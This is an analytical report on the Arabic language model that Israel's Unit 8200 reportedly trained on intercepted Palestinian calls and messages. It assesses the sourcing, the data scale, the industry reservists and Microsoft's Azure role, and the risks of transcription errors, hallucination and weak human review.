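# Unit 8200's Arabic language model trained on intercepted communications

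## What was reported about the model, and on what evidence?

Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit of Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, intercepts and analyses communications, much as the National Security Agency does in the United States. It dates from 1952 and has between 5,000 and 10,000 members, most of them conscripts aged 18 to 21. On 6 March 2025, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language publication Local Call and the British newspaper the Guardian reported that the unit was building a large language model of spoken Arabic, comparable to the one behind ChatGPT, and training it on Palestinians' intercepted phone calls and text messages. Almost everything public about the model comes from their joint investigation, a lecture that an intelligence officer gave in 2024, and a New York Times report published seven weeks after the investigation.

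A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next piece of text. A program that predicts well enough can also answer questions, summarise and translate. Its training data matters because it can reproduce only the patterns in that text. Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warn that on subjective matters a model may rely too heavily on its training data and answer wrongly. They add that models tend towards an English-speaking outlook, since English text is the easiest to get. In Arabic, books, newspapers and official documents use Standard Arabic, the formal written language, while people talk and text in regional dialects that seldom reach the public internet. A model trained only on Standard Arabic will therefore handle a phone call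 from Hebron badly. Unit 8200 had a great many private calls and messages in these dialects.

### The claims of March 2025

*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, +972 Magazine's version of the joint investigation, reported that Unit 8200 was training the model on millions of Arabic conversations from the occupied territories. Sources told the reporters that the main benefit to the army would be speed, because the model could work through large quantities of surveillance material and "answer questions" about particular people. Work on it began before the Gaza war, and after October 2023 it was helped by reservists who worked on language models at technology companies in civilian life. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters did not know whether the army had since put it to use.

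The article also predicts that the model would probably lead to more arrests of Palestinians. No source described such arrests. The reporters inferred this from how the army already uses smaller, narrower language models, with which Unit 8200 transcribes, translates, sorts and searches what it intercepts. Evidence that the model exists is not evidence for this prediction. The magazine's standpoint, evident in the title's word "weaponizes", is also relevant when weighing the article's claims.

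Other outlets, including the Jerusalem Post and the Saudi newspaper Arab News, soon covered the story. Their articles mostly retell the joint investigation, so they add little evidence for its claims. However, they preserve details that +972 Magazine left out of its own text, and the Jerusalem Post also obtained a comment from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF).

### Who vouches for what

Three Israeli security sources "with knowledge of its development" confirmed to the reporters that the model exists. All three are anonymous, which is expected because Unit 8200 forbids its soldiers to say publicly that they serve there. But this means readers cannot judge how closely each source was involved in the work, or whether any of them had seen the model answer a question. The three sources' agreement covers only the model's existence. For many of the details, +972 Magazine cites "one source" or "a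 security source", and it does not always make clear whether that person is one of the three.

An intelligence source said that "AI amplifies power" and spoke of tracking human rights activists and watching Palestinian construction in the West Bank. +972 Magazine describes the source as having closely followed the army's work on language models in recent years. The remark is about what AI tools in general allow an intelligence officer to do. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like AI tool targeting Palestinians, says investigation* (Arab News, 2025) quotes the same words immediately after a passage on the unit's smaller, earlier programs. The quotation is therefore weak evidence of what anyone has done with the Arabic model, though it is good evidence of how at least one insider thinks about surveillance with AI.

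Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff gave his account under his own name. He spoke about the project in 2024, before the investigation appeared, at DefenseML, a conference in Tel Aviv, but few people outside the room took notice. He said that the army had set up a team to study military uses of generative AI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The team found that existing models could handle Standard Arabic but not the dialects, and the Military Intelligence Directorate concluded that it needed its own model. Sayedoff said that the team had tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic".

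This lecture is better evidence than any of the anonymous testimony. Sayedoff described the project publicly under his own name, when no newspaper was asking him to confirm anything. His account agrees with the anonymous sources on the main points: the unit wanted a model of the dialects and used its own intelligence material to make one. However, the evidence for his role in the project is his own word. +972 Magazine calls him an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, while the Jerusalem Post calls him a former officer who said he had been part of the development. Both descriptions can be true if he had left the army by the time the newspapers wrote. The scale of the data is also uncertain, because "sought to collect" ("tried" in the Jerusalem Post) describes an aim, and conference speakers may exaggerate. Sayedoff also told the audience that the team's first thought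 on seeing ChatGPT was to replace every intelligence officer with AI agents, but it made little progress towards anything like that at first.

Ori Goshen, the other named witness, is from outside the army. He is co-founder and co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, and he confirmed on the record that some of his employees took part in the project during their reserve duty. His confirmation is evidence that the project existed and that industry specialists worked on it as reservists, but it supports nothing further about the model. When he talked about lists of suspects, or about asking a chatbot whether two people had ever met, he was explaining what LLMs could offer intelligence agencies in general. The larger companies gave the reporters no such confirmation. Google said only that it has employees who do reserve duty in various countries and that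 this work has no connection to the company, while Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

The article also quotes outsiders, including a researcher at Human Rights Watch and the director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh. They criticize the project but don't give first-hand evidence about it.

### The figure of 100 billion words

The best-known number in the story, about 100 billion words of Arabic training data, comes from a single source who spoke to the reporters. According to Arab News, a different person said the data contains Palestinian and Lebanese dialects. In the remarks that the outlets quote, Sayedoff gave no number but spoke of "psychotic amounts" of intelligence information.

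Figures for Hebrew offer a rough test of whether 100 billion words is plausible. Sobelman and Genkin report that the developers of DictaLM 2.0 used about 50 billion words of text to adapt an existing model to Hebrew, and they estimate that training a large model from scratch takes tens of trillions of words. A collection of 100 billion words would be twice the size of the Hebrew collection and less than a hundredth of what they estimate for training from scratch. The figure is therefore believable for a project that taught dialect to an existing model, but far too small for one that started from scratch and aimed to match the leading commercial models.

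The figure of 100 billion words is hard to reconcile with the "millions" of conversations reported in the same article. Ten million conversations would have to average 10,000 words each to reach that total. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is more than an hour of talk, far longer than most phone calls. Either the unit used many more conversations than "millions" suggests, or it counted long message threads as single conversations, or much of the text came from somewhere else. +972 Magazine allows for the last possibility by saying that the unit obtained the words "in part" through surveillance of Palestinians, but nobody has said how large that part is.

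### The New York Times report

The main corroboration came on 25 April 2025 in the New York Times. *Israel’s A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025) describes a range of AI tools, including the Arabic model, that Israel had developed for use in the war, sometimes with fatal consequences.

Frenkel and Odenheimer's report shows that a second newsroom, with its own reporters and editors, judged the story sound enough to print. This makes it less likely that the first reporters misunderstood or embellished what they had heard. However, the story had already been public for seven weeks, and the joint investigation's three security sources are anonymous, so the same people could have spoken to both sets of journalists. If they did, the second report would do less to expose a mistake the sources themselves had made.

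### What the military said

The IDF gave brief replies in March 2025.

| Recipient | What the military would not discuss | What it asserted |
|---|---|---|
| The joint investigation, March 2025, in the text of +972 Magazine | The reporters' specific questions, "due to the sensitive nature of the information" | Professionals lead a "rigorous process" for any use of technological tools, to ensure maximum accuracy of the intelligence |
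| The Guardian, March 2025, as Arab News reports the reply | The question about the new tool | The military uses various intelligence methods to identify and thwart terrorist activity by hostile organisations in the Middle East |
| The Jerusalem Post, March 2025 | "Specific means and methods", including the way it processes information | The IDF uses a variety of methods and tools to detect and suppress terrorist activity by hostile organisations in the Middle East |

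The Jerusalem Post also prints a passage about "a meticulous process in every use of technological abilities", in which professional personnel are integral and the aim is the highest precision. The passage directly follows a sentence about the Guardian's questions, and the spokesperson may have given it to either the Guardian or the Jerusalem Post. It matches the reply in +972 Magazine in content, with slightly different English wording. The rest of the March replies overlap in the same way, including the mention of hostile organisations in the Middle East. The military probably wrote one statement that the outlets translated and trimmed differently, and if so, the March replies amount to a single response.

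That response is about accuracy and professional staff, but it gives no error rate and does not explain what the professionals check. According to the Jerusalem Post, the Guardian had asked how Unit 8200 would prevent inaccuracies and biases, and the military did not answer. The military also did not address whether it may train a program on the private conversations of people it does not suspect of anything.

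The military did not deny in any of these replies that the model exists. This proves little by itself, since armed forces often refuse to confirm or deny intelligence programmes, but it means somewhat more here because Israeli officials do reject particular claims about AI when they want to. In *הטכנולוגיה שבמוקד סערת נז"א, והטענה המופרכת בסרט*, a Hebrew article of 14 September 2026 for the news site Ynet, Ben Kimon (2026) reports official reactions to a film about AI and civilian deaths in Gaza. An interviewee in the film said that commanders had approved a strike expecting 500 deaths. A senior military official called that number baseless and said that approvals extend to a few dozen at most. Security officials also told Ben Kimon that the military does use algorithms to incriminate targets, and that at least two people examine each target before a strike. Nobody has issued a comparably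 specific rebuttal of the reports about the Arabic model.

The military has been open about another chatbot, Genie. Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret* describes the system, which officers of the IDF's C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate showed to Ynet. The directorate is responsible for military computing and communications. Genie answers commanders' questions by fetching records from the army's own operational database and passing them to an open-source language model, which composes the answer. Its developers explained this method, and said that accuracy was their biggest challenge and that they did not yet fully trust the trial version for decision-making. The spokesperson would not answer questions of this kind about the Arabic model.

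A more recent official account of the military's AI dates from 2 November 2026, when the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gathered the general staff and brigade commanders in Beersheba for a day on the subject. Kempinski (2026), in *מהתרעה על טילים ועד תכנון תקיפות*, a Hebrew report for the broadcaster Arutz Sheva, lists the uses the military described, from missile warnings and the sorting of missile fragments to the planning of strikes. The list includes intelligence systems that process large amounts of information from different sources for commanders, but not a language model of spoken Arabic. This may be because the new AI division in Kempinski's report belongs to the computing directorate that built Genie, while Unit 8200 answers to Military Intelligence, which has more reason to keep its methods secret.

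## How was the model built, and who helped?

The army team that formed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made slow progress until the Gaza war brought in outside experts. Nobody has published exact dates for the steps in between.

### OpenAI's refusal

According to +972 Magazine, Unit 8200 asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, and OpenAI refused. OpenAI also refused to let the unit build the model into its own internal system, which has no internet connection.

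Unit 8200 practically had to be able to use the model offline. ChatGPT sends users' questions over the internet to outside servers, so an intelligence unit that relied on it would be sending its secrets to a foreign company. To run the model offline, the unit would have needed its own copy of the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Ori Goshen of AI21 Labs told the reporters that a security agency cannot work with a service like ChatGPT and has to find a way to run AI on a closed network.

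+972 Magazine gives neither a source nor a date for the refusal, and OpenAI declined to comment. A refusal would have been consistent with OpenAI's rules. Until January 2024, its terms prohibited "military and warfare" uses, according to *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, a January 2025 +972 Magazine article based on records from Israel's Defense Ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary.

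The same records show that the army soon got OpenAI's technology another way. In August 2023 it began buying GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Its use of GPT-4 after October 2023 was 20 times the pre-war level. OpenAI told the reporters only that it "does not have a partnership with the IDF", which is consistent with the records because the army was buying from Microsoft. About a third of the army's purchases were for systems isolated from the internet, but the records don't show whether GPT-4 ran on any of them.

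### Why existing models could not follow a phone call

Even a copy of OpenAI's model would not have solved the unit's problem with dialects. In Standard Arabic, "I'm waiting for you in front of the school now" is *ana antaziruka amama l-madrasa al-an* (أنا أنتظرك أمام المدرسة الآن). A Palestinian on the phone would more likely say *ana bastannak quddam il-madrase halla* (أنا بستناك قدام المدرسة هلأ). The two versions share the words for "I" and "school", but the verb, the preposition and the word for "now" are different. Spoken dialects also have no official spelling, so people type *halla* in several ways. Some Palestinians use another word for "now".

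Newspapers and books contain many sentences with *antaziruka* but few with the dialect verb *bastannak*, so a model trained mostly on them has little data for interpreting *bastannak*.

Sayedoff's claim that existing models could handle only Standard Arabic is probably too absolute. *The Landscape of Arabic Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that models struggle to understand or produce dialect because developers train them mainly on Standard Arabic.

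Very little transcribed Palestinian speech is public. *Fisher Levantine Arabic Conversational Telephone Speech* (Maamouri, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2007), one of the standard research collections, contains 45 hours of speech from 279 phone calls in the dialects of the eastern Mediterranean. Only 15% of the speakers came from Palestine, which would be about seven hours of speech if everyone spoke equally. The callers were mostly strangers discussing an assigned topic, which produces a wide vocabulary but makes people speak more formally.

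A newer collection, *DiaSet* (Israeli, Naaman and colleagues, 2024), is closer to what Unit 8200 needed. It contains hand-transcribed conversations in Palestinian dialect, some between YouTube influencers and their guests and others between volunteers and an interviewer. DiaSet has 644,800 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the Fisher calls would add roughly 400,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Other collections exist, but these two together come to about a million words, and the figure reported for the Arabic model is 100,000 times as large. The speakers in both collections also knew they were being recorded, so neither captures much of how relatives and friends talk when they think they are alone.

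Civilian developers have tried to fill the gap with machine translation. The survey describes how the makers of Fanar, an Arabic model that specialises in dialects, translate English text into Standard Arabic and Standard Arabic into dialects. This method doesn't require private calls, but the resulting text only imitates dialect, and a model trained on it may copy the translation program's mistakes.

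A team facing the same problem today would have a much better choice of models to build on than Unit 8200 had when it began. Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, reported the October 2026 launch of Jais 3, which a university and a company in Abu Dhabi designed to master Arabic dialects. The Jais platform can transcribe Standard Arabic and the dialects of 19 Arab countries, but that coverage doesn't show how accurately Jais would understand a call from Hebron. The survey's comparisons are with models of GPT-4o's generation, so its conclusions may already be too harsh for the newest ones.

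### Gathering the conversations

In late 2022 Unit 8200 had few such alternatives, but it did have the recordings. According to The Jerusalem Post, officers had to gather all the spoken Arabic the unit had obtained in "a centralized place". Some of this work may predate ChatGPT. +972 Magazine's August 2025 article *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200 from 2021 to 2024, had earlier led a project that joined several intelligence databases on Palestinians.

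Sayedoff said the aim was to collect all the state's Arabic data, but he also said the team focused only on "the dialects that hate us". Perhaps the team gathered everything and then trained the model on a selection. The joint investigation's sources said the team also trained the model to recognise the military terms that armed groups use.

Most of what people say on the phone has nothing to do with armed groups. One security source gave the example of someone calling to say they are waiting outside the school. An intelligence officer has no use for this call, but the source described it as "gold" for a model like this.

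During training, the program receives the start of a sentence and assigns a probability to each possible next word. It then compares its prediction with the word the speaker used and adjusts its weights to make that word slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the call or judge its importance, because the next word is the answer. From many calls like the one outside the school, a model can learn how a dialect verb attaches "you" to its ending, or what kind of word usually follows *quddam*. People planning an attack use the same verbs and prepositions, but calls about attacks are too rare to teach a model ordinary language well on their own. The team therefore had a reason to keep the conversations an analyst would throw away, whatever this meant for the privacy of the people in them.

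If all 100 billion words were speech at 150 words a minute, they would fill about 11 million hours, and one person listening day and night would need more than 1,200 years to hear them. Frenkel and Odenheimer reported that the data also included text messages and social media posts, and nobody has said how much of it was speech.

Any calls in the collection had to be transcribed before the model could train on them. Listening to 11 million hours of audio would take all 10,000 members of Unit 8200 more than six months of full-time work, and typing takes longer than listening. So if calls made up a large part of the data, software must have transcribed most of them. The unit's smaller language models already transcribe spoken Arabic, but no source says whether they prepared the training text. If they did, some of their errors ended up in the training data. When a transcription program regularly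 gets a word wrong, a model trained on its transcripts learns the wrong word as if it were dialect.

### The reservists and "The Studio"

+972 Magazine describes the start of the war as the turning point. As the army mobilised its reservists, Unit 8200 sought out Israelis who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. A security source said they brought knowledge that had been "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide".

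The source did not say what this knowledge was, but some of it is easy to guess. To train a large model, developers have to filter junk and duplicates out of the data, divide the computation among many chips, and notice early when a training run is going wrong. A model that has learned to predict text also needs further training on example questions and answers before it works as a chatbot. Companies don't publish everything they learn about these steps, so an experienced engineer could have saved the unit months of failed attempts.

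Frenkel and Odenheimer add that Unit 8200 set up a hub known as "The Studio" to match experts with AI projects, and that reservists from Google, Meta and Microsoft worked alongside the unit's regular soldiers. Because The Studio served AI projects in general, having worked there is not evidence of having worked on the Arabic model. No one has published how many reservists worked on the model, who they were or what they did. AI21 Labs is the only employer that has confirmed its staff took part.

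Google's reply that its employees' reserve duty has no connection to the company is fair but incomplete. The army calls up reservists as citizens, and an employer that loses a worker to reserve duty has not sold or donated anything. But Unit 8200 wanted these people because of what they had learned in their jobs, and Google did not address this.

Google and Amazon provide the military with cloud computing and AI services under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, the Associated Press reported in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). None of the reports on the Arabic model mentions Nimbus as part of its development or describes any sale by Meta or AI21 Labs for it.

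Microsoft also supplied engineers, but on a commercial basis. According to leaked records that +972 Magazine examined, the Defense Ministry paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of Microsoft engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024, or about a dozen engineers working full time. Dozens of army units bought such support. One intelligence officer said Microsoft's developers were so embedded that he thought of them as people who already worked with Unit 8200. He was talking about a prewar surveillance system, and the article does not mention the Arabic model.

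### Microsoft, Azure and the cut-off of September 2025

Mednick and colleagues found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the week leading up to 7 October. +972 Magazine found that its use of Azure AI services rose 64-fold between the month before the war and March 2024. The two investigations used different records and starting points, but both found a large increase. Translation made up about half of the army's average monthly use of these services in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter.

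An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate what it gathered through mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages. Unit 8200 trained the Arabic model on this kind of material.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls in a separate area of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sariel had discussed the plan with the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Before then, the unit could keep the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects because its own servers had no room for more. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit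 8200.

The expansion is relevant to the Arabic model even if Azure was not directly involved in building it. By the time ChatGPT appeared, Unit 8200 had the means to keep almost everyone's calls. A unit that kept only suspects' calls would have had far fewer everyday conversations, such as those about waiting outside a school.

Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. After the article came out, the IDF went further, stating that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. This became hard to believe on 25 September, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Defense Ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing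 Microsoft review*). He also announced that Microsoft had disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions used by a unit in the ministry.

This reversed Microsoft's position from May, when Microsoft (2025) said that two reviews had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It also warned then that it cannot see what customers do on their own servers or what the ministry does in clouds run by other companies. The later investigation was similarly limited because Microsoft examined its own business records and did not open the ministry's files. It could establish that the ministry was using storage and AI services, but not whether anyone had trained a language model on the stored data.

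The cut-off was also partial. Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged and promised stronger human rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, states that the company still provides the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services, including translation. It also cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the disputed data to a competitor's cloud. In 2026 a senior military official told the Israeli news site Ynet that the IDF was continuing to advance its AI with help from other major international companies (*Shaping the new battlefield*). The official did not name the companies, and the article is about AI in the fighting in Iran and Lebanon.

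None of these sources ties the Arabic model to Azure. The joint investigation mentions Azure only as the place where the army bought OpenAI's model. The recordings on Azure could have supplied some of the training data, since they belonged to the same unit and came from the same population. It is less likely that the model was also trained there, because the unit wanted an offline system, but nobody has ruled it out.

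### What nobody has published

The model's number of weights, a rough guide to how much it can learn and how much computing power it needs, is unknown. Nor has anyone said whether the team started from an existing base model, though the amount of data suggests that it did. There is another hint in the Jerusalem Post's account, which lists the Standard Arabic training of many open-source and commercial models among the team's difficulties, so the team had presumably tried some of them.

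There is no public information about the hardware either, but a rough calculation shows what training might have required. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. If 100 billion Arabic words make 200 billion tokens, a fairly small model of 7 billion weights would need about 8 × 10²¹ operations. A hundred chips that each sustain 125 trillion operations a second would finish in about eight days. A model ten times as large would take eleven weeks. An army can own this many chips, so Unit 8200 would not have needed a commercial cloud for the training. But the head of the army's computing unit has said that the ground invasion of Gaza in late October 2023 exhausted the military's own computing resources, just as the industry experts were arriving.

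Unit 8200 has not released test scores for the Arabic model either, and no outside researcher has reported testing it. Civilian developers usually test their models on shared sets of questions, and Fanar's developers also had more than 300 people from various Arab countries try theirs and comment on it.

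## What can the model do, and how reliable are its answers?

The joint investigation's sources expected the model to answer analysts' questions about particular people. Nobody has published a question that an analyst asked it about a real person, or its answer. The clearest illustration is a general example from Ori Goshen, who told +972 Magazine that asking a chatbot questions such as whether two people had ever met could replace "primitive search tools". He said a chatbot could also determine whether someone had ever committed a particular act.

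### Have these two people ever met?

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether two men, Samir and Khaled, have ever met. A keyword search for "Khaled" returns every transcript that contains the name, including those about other Khaleds, but misses calls in which friends refer to him as Abu Omar ("father of Omar"). Searching for "meet" helps little, because people who are about to meet usually say something like "I'm downstairs". The analyst has to read the results and work out the answer.

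Some tools already do more than match words. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he used Microsoft's Azure to find conversations between two people within a 50-page document. Azure could also find passages in which people gave each other directions, which the military could cross-reference with its own systems to pinpoint a location. The officer still had to read the passages and draw the conclusion himself.

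A chatbot with retrieval would also draft the conclusion. Retrieval, the method Genie uses, fetches records for a language model to base its answer on. In a common design, software turns every record into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the analyst's question the same way and fetches the closest records, perhaps twenty out of many millions. The model receives the question and those records as one text and writes an answer. One record might be a call in which Samir says he is waiting for Abu Omar at the garage, and another might be a message Khaled sent ten minutes later, apologising for being late. The model could combine them and answer that the two men probably met, although neither record contains the word "meet".

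Nobody has published the Arabic model's design, so it can only be inferred that the model retrieves records to answer questions. Goshen said the key benefit of LLMs for intelligence agencies was retrieving data scattered across several sources, and Frenkel and Odenheimer reported in the New York Times that officers had connected the chatbot to multimedia databases. The way models learn is another reason to expect retrieval. In training, a model learns patterns that recur across many conversations, but it seldom retains the details of a single phone call, and it has no information about calls made after its training ended. An analyst who wants facts about Samir therefore needs the records. If the inference is right, Unit 8200 uses its intercepted conversations both to teach the model the dialect and as the database it answers from.

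The head of Genie's development team told Wullman that the chatbot answers only from approved sources and backs its responses with references. An analyst could then open the two records about the garage and see that Khaled apologised for being late but may never have arrived. It is unknown whether the Arabic model gives references. Even if it does, a "no" would be harder to check than a "yes", because there is no record to open. A "no" could mean that the two men never met, that they met without mentioning it on the phone, or that the search fetched the wrong twenty records.

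### Has Unit 8200 used the model?

The joint investigation found that Unit 8200 was still training the model in the second half of 2024, but could not establish whether the army had deployed it. Frenkel and Odenheimer's sources said that officers had built a chatbot early in the war and were using it by September 2024, when Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. According to the sources, the officers used it to distinguish between dialects and gauge reactions to the killing.

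Both accounts could be true. Developers often use one version of a model while they train the next. The joint investigation's sources may also have meant deployment to ordinary analysts, while the New York Times's sources described a small team's trial. Or there may have been two programs, such as an early chatbot adapted from an existing model and a larger model still in training. A single project seems more likely, because both accounts describe Unit 8200 working with reservists from technology companies on a model of spoken dialects. In March 2025, before the Nasrallah story was public, the Jerusalem Post had also mentioned Lebanese dialects in the training data.

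Errors matter much less when the chatbot gauges the reaction to Nasrallah's death than when it answers a question about one person, such as Samir, because a single misread message can decide that answer. If the chatbot misreads one post in ten at random, the errors partly cancel out over thousands of posts, and the overall picture may still be roughly right. They don't cancel out if it misreads one group more than others, such as young people who use a lot of slang.

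There is no known report of anyone using the Arabic model in 2025 or 2026. The closest is an account of Genie in the 2026 war with Iran. Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* reports that the IDF built Genie into its core command systems, where it answers questions about orders, summarises classified documents and transcribes conversations. The article does not mention Unit 8200's model. A senior military official also told Ynet that AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks independently, were already running in undisclosed systems. The Arabic model could be part of one of these, but the official gave no details.

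Unit 8200 has probably not abandoned a project that took this much effort, and its silence is not evidence that it has.

### The mistakes officers described

Everything known about the Arabic model's failures comes from the officers who spoke to the New York Times. The chatbot sometimes failed to recognise modern slang and English words written in Arabic letters, so dialect specialists had to correct its work. Such words are common in text messages. For example, the verb *shayyar* (شيّر), to share something online, is the English word "share" with Arabic grammar. A model trained on older conversations would have had few examples of it to learn from, and new slang keeps appearing after training ends.

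The chatbot also returned photos of pipes when officers wanted guns. The cause is not public. Image search ranks pictures by how closely they match the request, so it may have confused the two because a pipe looks a lot like a gun barrel. The confusion may also have come from the Arabic word *masura*, which can mean either a pipe or the barrel of a gun. Officers can easily see that a photo shows the wrong object, but they would have more trouble noticing a false statement in text, such as a claim that Samir and Khaled had met in March.

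Despite these errors, officers said the chatbot had sped up research considerably. They gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, because an unreliable tool can still save time when checking an answer is quicker than finding one. Checking whether two phone calls support an answer takes minutes, while finding those calls by keyword might take days. Analysts save less time if they have to repeat the search to be sure, and they save the most if they don't check the answer at all.

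### How wrong answers arise

Errors can enter during transcription, before the language model receives any text. Researchers measure these errors by word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 transcription models on Palestinian Arabic and found word error rates from 45.6% to 82.7%.

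Newer tests on neighbouring dialects gave better results. In *Almieyar* (September 2026), which tested systems on dialect speakers describing pictures, the best system had an error rate of 33.6% on Levantine Arabic, the group of dialects that includes Palestinian. In *Sada-ASR* (November 2026), two recent systems had error rates of 23% to 25% on Lebanese and about 20% on Syrian. The tests used different recordings, so the lower error rates reflect easier audio or dialects as well as progress. Unit 8200's own programs may do better, since the unit has far more recorded dialect to train on, but it has not published their error rates.

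Many of these errors are harmless. One of the systems in *Sada-ASR* often writes Lebanese words in their Standard Arabic forms, such as *akthar* for *aktar* ("more"), which counts as an error but which any reader would understand. Other errors change the answer. *Ma shufto* (ما شفته) means "I didn't see him", and *shufto* means "I saw him". If the program drops *ma*, Samir's denial that he saw Khaled becomes a statement that he did. The chatbot could then quote and cite the transcript accurately and still be wrong. The analyst would have to listen to the recording to find out, which Mednick and colleagues describe as an extra step. They also report that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, can make up text, including violent rhetoric. This error is especially dangerous in a system that searches for threats.

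The language model can add errors of its own by hallucinating, which means giving a fluent answer that is false or has no basis in its data. This happens because the model produces likely text, and a likely sentence about two men who know each other may be false. Goshen described LLMs as "probabilistic models" whose answers often make no sense, and he accepted that relying on them blindly could lead to mistakes.

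*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 Arabic questions, with people marking the answers. GPT-5 did best, with false statements in 25% of its answers, compared with 69% to 85% for the four models built specially for Arabic. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many of the questions for causing hallucinations, and the models had no documents to consult. The Arabic models were also small, and better models have come out since.

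The kinds of question that misled the models matter more here than the percentages. Questions with a false premise caused hallucinations in every model. For example, the models were asked in which year the singers Mohammed Abdu and Umm Kulthum performed together, though the two never did. An analyst who asks "Where did Samir and Khaled meet?" may also be assuming something false. "Have they met?" is a safer question, but an analyst who already suspects the two men might not think to ask it.

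Retrieval should help, because it gives the model records to work from, but it does not remove the problem. *AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also tested 12 models on summarising 100 Arabic news articles. Each model received the article's text, much as a chatbot with retrieval receives records. The most common errors were still invented content and statements that departed from the article. A phone call is harder to summarise than a news article, because the speakers leave out whatever they both already know.

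The model can also draw false links between people without inventing any text. If the database merges two men called Khaled into one profile, later answers about either of them may draw on both men's calls. Relatives who share a phone cause a similar problem. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who now researches military and security studies at Oxford, told +972 Magazine that an analyst with a tool like ChatGPT might detect threats that humans would miss, even before they arise. But she warned that it also "risks drawing false connections and faulty conclusions". A system that links people on weaker evidence will find more real connections, but also more false ones.

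### From one question to a list of suspects

Goshen's other example was a list of suspects for arrest. Even a fairly accurate system can produce a very inaccurate list when real threats are rare. In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, 1,000 are real threats, and a system flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
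| Everyone else | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,930 | 979,070 |

Of the 20,930 people on the list, 950 are threats, or about one in 22. The system wrongly flags only 2% of innocent people, but there are so many innocent people that these errors make up most of the list. At ten minutes per name, an analyst would need about 3,500 hours to check the whole list, nearly two years of full-time work.

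The same system's flags would be correct far more often if other evidence had already narrowed down the group. If 1,000 of 10,000 people were real threats, it would flag 950 of them and 180 other people, so 84% of the people flagged would be real threats. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows which group the system searched.

A chatbot has no single error rate to use in this calculation, because its error rate depends on the question, its wording and the records the search fetches. The 2% describes a program that makes the same yes-or-no decision about everyone. In *HalluScore*, GPT-5 hallucinated on 21% of the questions that required reasoning and 33% of those about Arab culture. The Arabic model Allam had the lowest hallucination scores in *AraHalluEval*, yet it hallucinated on 69% of the questions in *HalluScore*. An answer can also be right on the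 main point and wrong about a date or a name.

Unit 8200 could measure the model's error rate on one fixed question by asking the model that question about a large sample of people for whom the unit already had reliable answers. That rate would not apply to other questions analysts asked.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

In response to concerns about accuracy, the IDF says that professionals oversee its use of technology. The military told Mednick and colleagues that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. But an intelligence officer told them he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described a case in which software mistranslated the Arabic for "payment" as "payload" and people ended up on a target list. Someone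 caught that mistake, but Khlaaf warned that reviewers under time pressure often won't, because people tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for other evidence.

The most serious evidence about human review concerns Lavender, a program the army used in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army bombed many of them, usually at home with their families, although the program had a known error rate of 10%. Presumably, one in ten names on the list was wrong. Their sources said that human approval was a "rubber stamp" and that soldiers treated the program's output "as if it were a human decision".

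Israeli security officials gave Ben Kimon a different account in September 2026. They said at least two people are involved before any strike. An intelligence officer approves the target, and then a commander in the Operations Directorate approves the attack. This rebuts the idea that a computer launches strikes by itself, but it doesn't answer the complaint about Lavender. The sources who made that complaint also said that a person approved each name, and two people can approve a target as quickly as one if neither looks at the evidence.

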